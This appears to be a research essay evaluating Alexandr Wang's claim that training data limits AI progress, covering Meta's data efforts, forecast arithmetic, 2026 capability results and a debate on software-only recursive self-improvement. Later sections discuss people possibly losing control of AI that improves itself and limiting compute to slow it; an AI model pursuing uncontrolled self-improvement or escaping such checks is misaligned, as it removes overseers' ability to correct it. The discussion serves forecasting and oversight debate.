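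Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion in June 2025, when Wang moved to Meta. Other labs then cut back their work with Scale so that Meta could not see what data they wanted most, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. This suggests that they considered their choice of data valuable. But other suppliers filled the gap, and AI progress did not visibly slow. Expert tasks therefore seem to be expensive, but their supply can grow, so they limit progress less strictly than the stock of internet text does.

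This evidence doesn't show whether data's share of AI budgets has risen, as Wang predicted. The whole market is now perhaps five times the revenue that The Twenty Minute VC forecast for Scale by the end of 2024, but this compares an industry with one company. Meta's capital spending also nearly doubled in one year, so its spending on data would have had to grow at the same rate to keep its share.

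### Meta under Wang

Wang's move to Meta gave him control over both data and a very large supply of compute, but his first advice to Zuckerberg was about neither. In April 2025, after a 44-minute call, he sent Zuckerberg a long memo. Zuckerberg recalled its first principle as the need for a small number of exceptionally able people, and Witman reports the second as a willingness to start again from scratch. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence*, from July 2025, named talent and compute as Meta's two main shortcomings. A year later, Kan and colleagues listed data, talent and compute as the requirements for a frontier model and described data as Meta's newest advantage.

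Wang gave data a modest role in his October 2026 interviews and did not call it the biggest barrier to progress. The host of Cheeky Pint asked whether Meta's large amount of image and video data gave it an advantage in training models on pictures. Zuckerberg called the data very helpful. Wang agreed, but said that a lot of it came down to how focused a lab was on the problem. In another interview, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), he described building a frontier model as a long production line in which preparing data sets is one of several stages. He compared research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds account for most of the value.

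Meta's methods followed Wang's earlier advice on measurement more closely. Huxiu reports that the Muse team listed more than 100 abilities, then tested and trained the model on each.

Meta also tried to record people at work, as Wang had recommended. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, its Model Capability Initiative, announced to staff in April 2026, captured keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and occasional screenshots from US employees' computers. Meta said it did this because its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). In an internal announcement, the company said models still handled dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts badly.

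Recordings can help even when a model learns by trial and error. Kan and colleagues explain that a task based on a recording is realistic from the start, and that the recording shows the state the software should be in when the work is done. A language model can also use thousands of recordings of people doing nearly the same job to draft a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the work. A person then checks the rubric and decides how much each criterion counts.

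More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta suspended it in June after an engineer found that staff across the company could see the collected data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) dates the pause to 22 June at the latest. On 9 July, Kan and colleagues still described Meta's concessions to staff as minor, so their optimism about this source of data was out of date.

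In September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had used the recordings to train any model. On 9 July, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* reported major gains in tool and computer use, and on 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reported state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. Meta evidently did not need a continuing supply of staff recordings to make that progress. A few months of recordings may have helped, but the tasks Meta's engineers were making are an equally plausible explanation.

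Meta assigned thousands of people to produce training data and environments. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* describes a memo that called for a "data engine" to speed up improvements to Meta's models, with one team for tasks, data collection and evaluations. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) says the resulting unit had 6,500 people, while Kan and colleagues count about 3,000 engineers making tasks and environments full-time. Many did not want to be there, and some called the unit "the gulag". Meta later relaxed the compulsory transfers, according to The State of AI.

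If Meta paid 3,000 engineers what Mechanize pays its own, it would spend about $1.2 billion a year, or less than 1% of its capital spending. Meta gave up more than that money, because it took these engineers away from its products. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to the work. This is some of the best evidence that Meta considered good tasks scarce. However, Meta was laying off about 10% of its staff at around the same time, so it may not have valued the engineers' previous work highly. A Meta executive also told Big Technology in 2026 that the company had "the compute and the data we need".

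### Whether human expertise will always help

On No Priors in 2024, a host asked Wang when human expertise would stop adding to models, and whether the answer was three years or never. "I think it's never," he said. He argued that people can pursue and adjust goals over a lifetime, while models had learned only from small pieces of human intelligence. He thought models would acquire this ability to pursue long-term goals only if people transferred it to them directly through data. He expected better architectures to improve performance dramatically but not to remove the limitation.

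Nobody can confirm that experts will "never" stop being able to improve models. As a general rule, the claim already fails in chess, where even a grandmaster can't usefully correct the best programs. Wang's reason for it has also weakened. Kan and colleagues note that a good coding task in mid-2026 has the model coordinate several other agents, a kind of task that did not exist seven months earlier. Models now learn to manage longer work by attempting it. Experts design many of the tasks, as Wang expected, but they don't have to demonstrate every decision.

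Wang's answer also conflated the value of experts who work with a model and the value of experts as a source of training data. He said the right test was whether a person and a model together do better work than the model alone. Experts can pass that test long after they have stopped being useful as a source of training data. In mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is valid, so training doesn't need an expert to mark it. Mathematicians still choose which problems matter and check that the formal statement means what they intended.

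Models do much worse when the only check is an expert's opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, guessing would score between about 45% and 55% only roughly two-thirds of the time, so 60% is only weak evidence of any skill. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

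In the year that OpenAI's models proved a conjecture open since 1991, models made no clear progress in judging research plans. Gains on checkable tasks did not carry over, which supports Wang's premise that a model needs data for the particular ability. Expert judgements are the obvious data to collect, and his "never" is most plausible here, but collecting them may not be enough. People match the labels only about three-quarters of the time, so a model trained on the labels would learn some experts' personal preferences as well as what makes a proposal good.

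## What the claim implies for forecasts

A shortage of data slows AI less if developers can make up for it with compute. They largely can in mathematics, but apparently not yet in judging research plans. A forecaster who accepts Wang's account of the data supply therefore still has to estimate how far compute can replace data.

### How a data limit enters a forecast

As an illustration, suppose that over two years a developer's compute grows 16-fold and its useful data grows 2.25-fold, while its algorithms stay the same. Let C and D be the amounts of compute and useful data relative to the start.

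If compute (C) grows 16-fold and data (D) grows 2.25-fold, progress (Q) depends on how the two combine. If neither can replace the other, the slower-growing input limits progress to 2.25-fold, Q = min(C, D), and about 86% of the compute adds nothing. If they combine as a geometric mean, Q = √(CD), progress is sixfold. The harmonic mean, Q = 2/(1/C + 1/D), gives a result between these two.

| How compute and data combine | Progress in two years | Years to sixfold progress |
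|---|---|---|
| The scarcer input sets the pace | 2.25-fold | 4.4 |
| Harmonic mean | 3.9-fold | 2.9 |
| Geometric mean | 6-fold | 2.0 |

Two forecasters can agree exactly on how fast data will grow and still disagree by more than two years about when AI will reach a given level of progress.

Limited data constrains pre-training less than the first row suggests. By the Chinchilla rule, 16 times the compute needs only four times the text, so 2.25 times the text is enough for about five times the compute. If developers can also turn compute into data, for example by having models invent and check their own problems, data will grow along with compute and the shortage may disappear.

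A data limit also matters only if no other limit comes first. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030 compared data with power, chips and latency (delays that limit the speed of a training run). If power shortages stopped training runs from growing in 2028, a text supply that lasted until 2030 would not limit them. Wang told ChinaTalk that "the real bottleneck in the medium timeframe is power rather than the actual chips". He was comparing the United States with China and did not rank power against data. But slower growth in compute would give the data supply more time to keep up.

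### Wang's forecasts in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AGI by 2027. In the same mid-2024 interview, Wang said he thought this was less likely than Aschenbrenner did, but plausible enough to prepare for. He saw no scenario in which AI hit a wall and was "doomed forever", but he thought compute, data and algorithms all had to improve together, and he expected that to take "a little bit longer than we expect, but not dramatically longer".

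He drew an analogy to self-driving cars, the industry where Scale had started. Companies promised them within two years and kept repeating the promise until the market crashed. Waymo's driverless cars reached San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix after about ten years.

The analogy with self-driving cars suggests a much longer delay than Wang's own words do. If AGI took five times as long as Aschenbrenner expected, it would arrive around 2040. Wang gave neither a date nor a probability, so his forecast is compatible with almost any date from 2028 to 2040. He didn't say that a lack of data had delayed self-driving cars, so the example supports caution about technology forecasts in general more than it supports the claim that data limits AI progress.

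That December he made more specific predictions. Kantrowitz (2024) reports in *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang’s Predictions for AI In 2025* that Wang was confident that scaling up models would depend more on data than on compute. In the interview itself, he was more moderate and called data "certainly just as important" as the other two pillars.

He also predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for consumer agents in 2025, meaning a product that ordinary people would trust with whole tasks such as planning a trip or managing a calendar. In September he had blamed agents' failure on a lack of recorded examples. Now he said that models could already do much of the work and that designing the right product was "like 99% of the challenge". If so, missing data was no longer the main limit on consumer agents.

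### Progress by late 2026

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, an error that a belief in a data limit would have encouraged. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

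Benjamin Todd's forecasts were better than most, but they still underestimated how fast AI would improve. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many critics accused him of believing company leaders' hype. He also used existing trends to project AI capabilities by the end of 2026, but models improved faster than he projected.

Software forecasts went out of date just as quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at the evaluation organisation METR, gave a median forecast that at the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time could do the same for tasks of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR soon estimated this length at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty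 range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By 5 March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

Progress in pre-training also sped up, which is harder to reconcile with a data wall. OpenAI published a measure of how badly 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text they have not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that this error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Wang was therefore fairly accurate about that period when he said in 2024 that pre-training had stalled. But the slow period ended, when a worsening shortage of data should have prolonged it.

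But OpenAI's test text came from its own code, and developers can generate and check code more easily than most other writing. The measurements also do not show whether more compute, better algorithms or better data caused the change. Better data could have ended the slow period, as Wang had hoped.

Wang's own timing has held up better than the idea of a data-limited slowdown. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), two of its creators, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With data up to July 2026, they raised this to about 75%. At the lower pace, the events of 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation at the higher pace gives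 mid-2027 to late 2028. Either timeline would be "a little bit longer" than the boldest forecasts, as Wang said, and far shorter than a comparison with self-driving cars would suggest.

The view that data is the main limit did better at predicting where progress would come from. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. This supports Wang's 2024 claim that post-training was by then driving progress, but it does not show that data mattered more than compute, because reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute.

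Data also seems to explain much of the earlier progress in pre-training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, took a published model design and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, and data accounts for roughly two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

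These gains are some of the best evidence for Wang's emphasis on data, but they did not come from the expert records he wanted. The 2019 data set contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later researchers found better data mainly through engineering, by collecting text from the whole web and training programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

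The largest training run in the experiment also used only 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a GPT-4-class model. Patel and Han think filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also argue that their measure misses a benefit of better designs, which made it possible to train on huge numbers of chips without the process breaking down.

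Wang's prediction that scaling in 2025 would depend more on data than on compute is hard to count as a success. Todd had named four sources of progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer before answering, and the software that lets them act as agents. All four kept working. The first three use large amounts of compute, and only the first two depend directly on training data.

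Wang was right about the year agents would arrive but mostly wrong about who would use them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the rise of agents to 2025, when Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began to do software tasks that took people hours. Programmers were handing over whole tasks, as Wang had said users would, but he had expected the breakthrough in everyday matters such as travel and email. Agents succeeded first in work where tests could show whether a model's output was right.

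### The November 2026 post

On 22 November 2026 Wang published a post on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof exists in Lean, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

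Wang wrote that models were clearly going to be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026) quotes him as adding that the remaining obstacles were "no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) paraphrases these as specialised knowledge, practical implementation and experimentation.

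Know-how sounds much like the frontier data of 2024. The financial analyst's unwritten reasoning and a bank's habits in dealing with wealthy clients are domain-specific know-how. In both years, Wang thought models lacked knowledge that experts have but seldom write down.

But his account of why this knowledge matters had changed. In 2024 he told ChinaTalk that collecting it would be "the hardest part of making AI a fundamental game changer", because a model would not gain an ability without data that reflected that ability. In his 2026 account, the model is already intelligent enough, and know-how is one of three obstacles to using that intelligence. A company might supply that know-how without training a new model, by giving an agent access to its files or letting staff correct the agent's work.

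The other two obstacles are further from the old claim. Plumbing presumably means connecting models to the software, records and permissions they need. An experiment produces data, but it requires time, equipment or compute, and a model has to run it because no expert yet knows the answer and could write it down. The post therefore keeps Wang's old view of what models lack but drops his claim that recorded human work mainly determines how capable they can become.

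His reply to critics also suggests that he had come to see compute as a way to control the pace of AI progress. Wang had warned that people might lose control of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. When readers reacted with alarm, he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". He pointed to Meta's decision to delay Muse by months, and to Zuckerberg's call to use most computing power for serving customers rather than for AI that improves itself. Withholding compute would do little to slow such systems if a shortage of data were already limiting them.

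### Limits on self-improving AI

Researchers disagree about how far AI could improve itself without more chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel's interview of 27 November, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind describes a "software-only singularity". Compute stays fixed, and the supply of data not generated by models stays roughly fixed. Better AI uses these resources more efficiently to build better AI, until perhaps ten years of progress take six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

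The arithmetic for compute and data also applies to compute and research labour. Ten years of progress in six months is a 20-fold speed-up. If the pace of progress is proportional to the geometric mean of research labour and experimental compute, and compute stays fixed, labs need 400 times as much research labour to reach that speed. They might get that labour by running many copies of a model, though the copies need chips too. If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimental compute and labs already use all they have, extra research labour won't speed up progress.

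Patel is more optimistic than Erdil because he thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models already do well. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that labs mostly want methods that measurably improve training, whether or not anyone understands why they work. A persistent system with knowledge of many fields can search for such methods. He expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030.

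He has some evidence that the process has begun. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic also reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But a doubling is much less than a 20-fold speed-up, and Anthropic was not limited to a fixed stock of compute.

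Experiments could slow the process if some ideas pay off only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new model design saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Part of the past gain from such ideas came from growing compute, so past progress overstates what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks the overstatement is small because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to make experiments much easier to run, but doubts that this alone will produce a very different kind of model.

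An objection from Cindy Wu, which Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), is closer to Wang's original claim. Before AI can improve a score, someone has to define a score that captures the real goal and can't be gamed. Wu argues that this takes data and environments, and that Patel avoids the hard part by assuming AI will automate them.

Patel replies that good general measures already exist. Labs can test how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematics problems it solves. He also draws on his study with Han to argue that if people improved pre-training data mainly by filtering text and generating more, they were doing ordinary machine-learning research, which AI could take over. This is a good answer for pre-training. It turns part of the data problem into a research problem, which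 weakens the case for treating data as a separate limit.

The answer works less well for skills that are hard to score. Patel concedes that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but can't be his video editor. Patel and Han also warn that researchers can improve a fixed body of text only so much, and that pre-training would lose its main source of progress if synthetic data could not add to that text. They did not test whether it can.

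Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to get around the shortage of recorded expertise by finding methods that learn from far fewer examples, as people do. A human editor, for example, can pick up a client's taste from a few corrected videos. If AI research produces models that learn this quickly, the shortage will delay them very little. Otherwise, AI could advance rapidly in mathematics and software while its progress in much other work still depends on people supplying the know-how.
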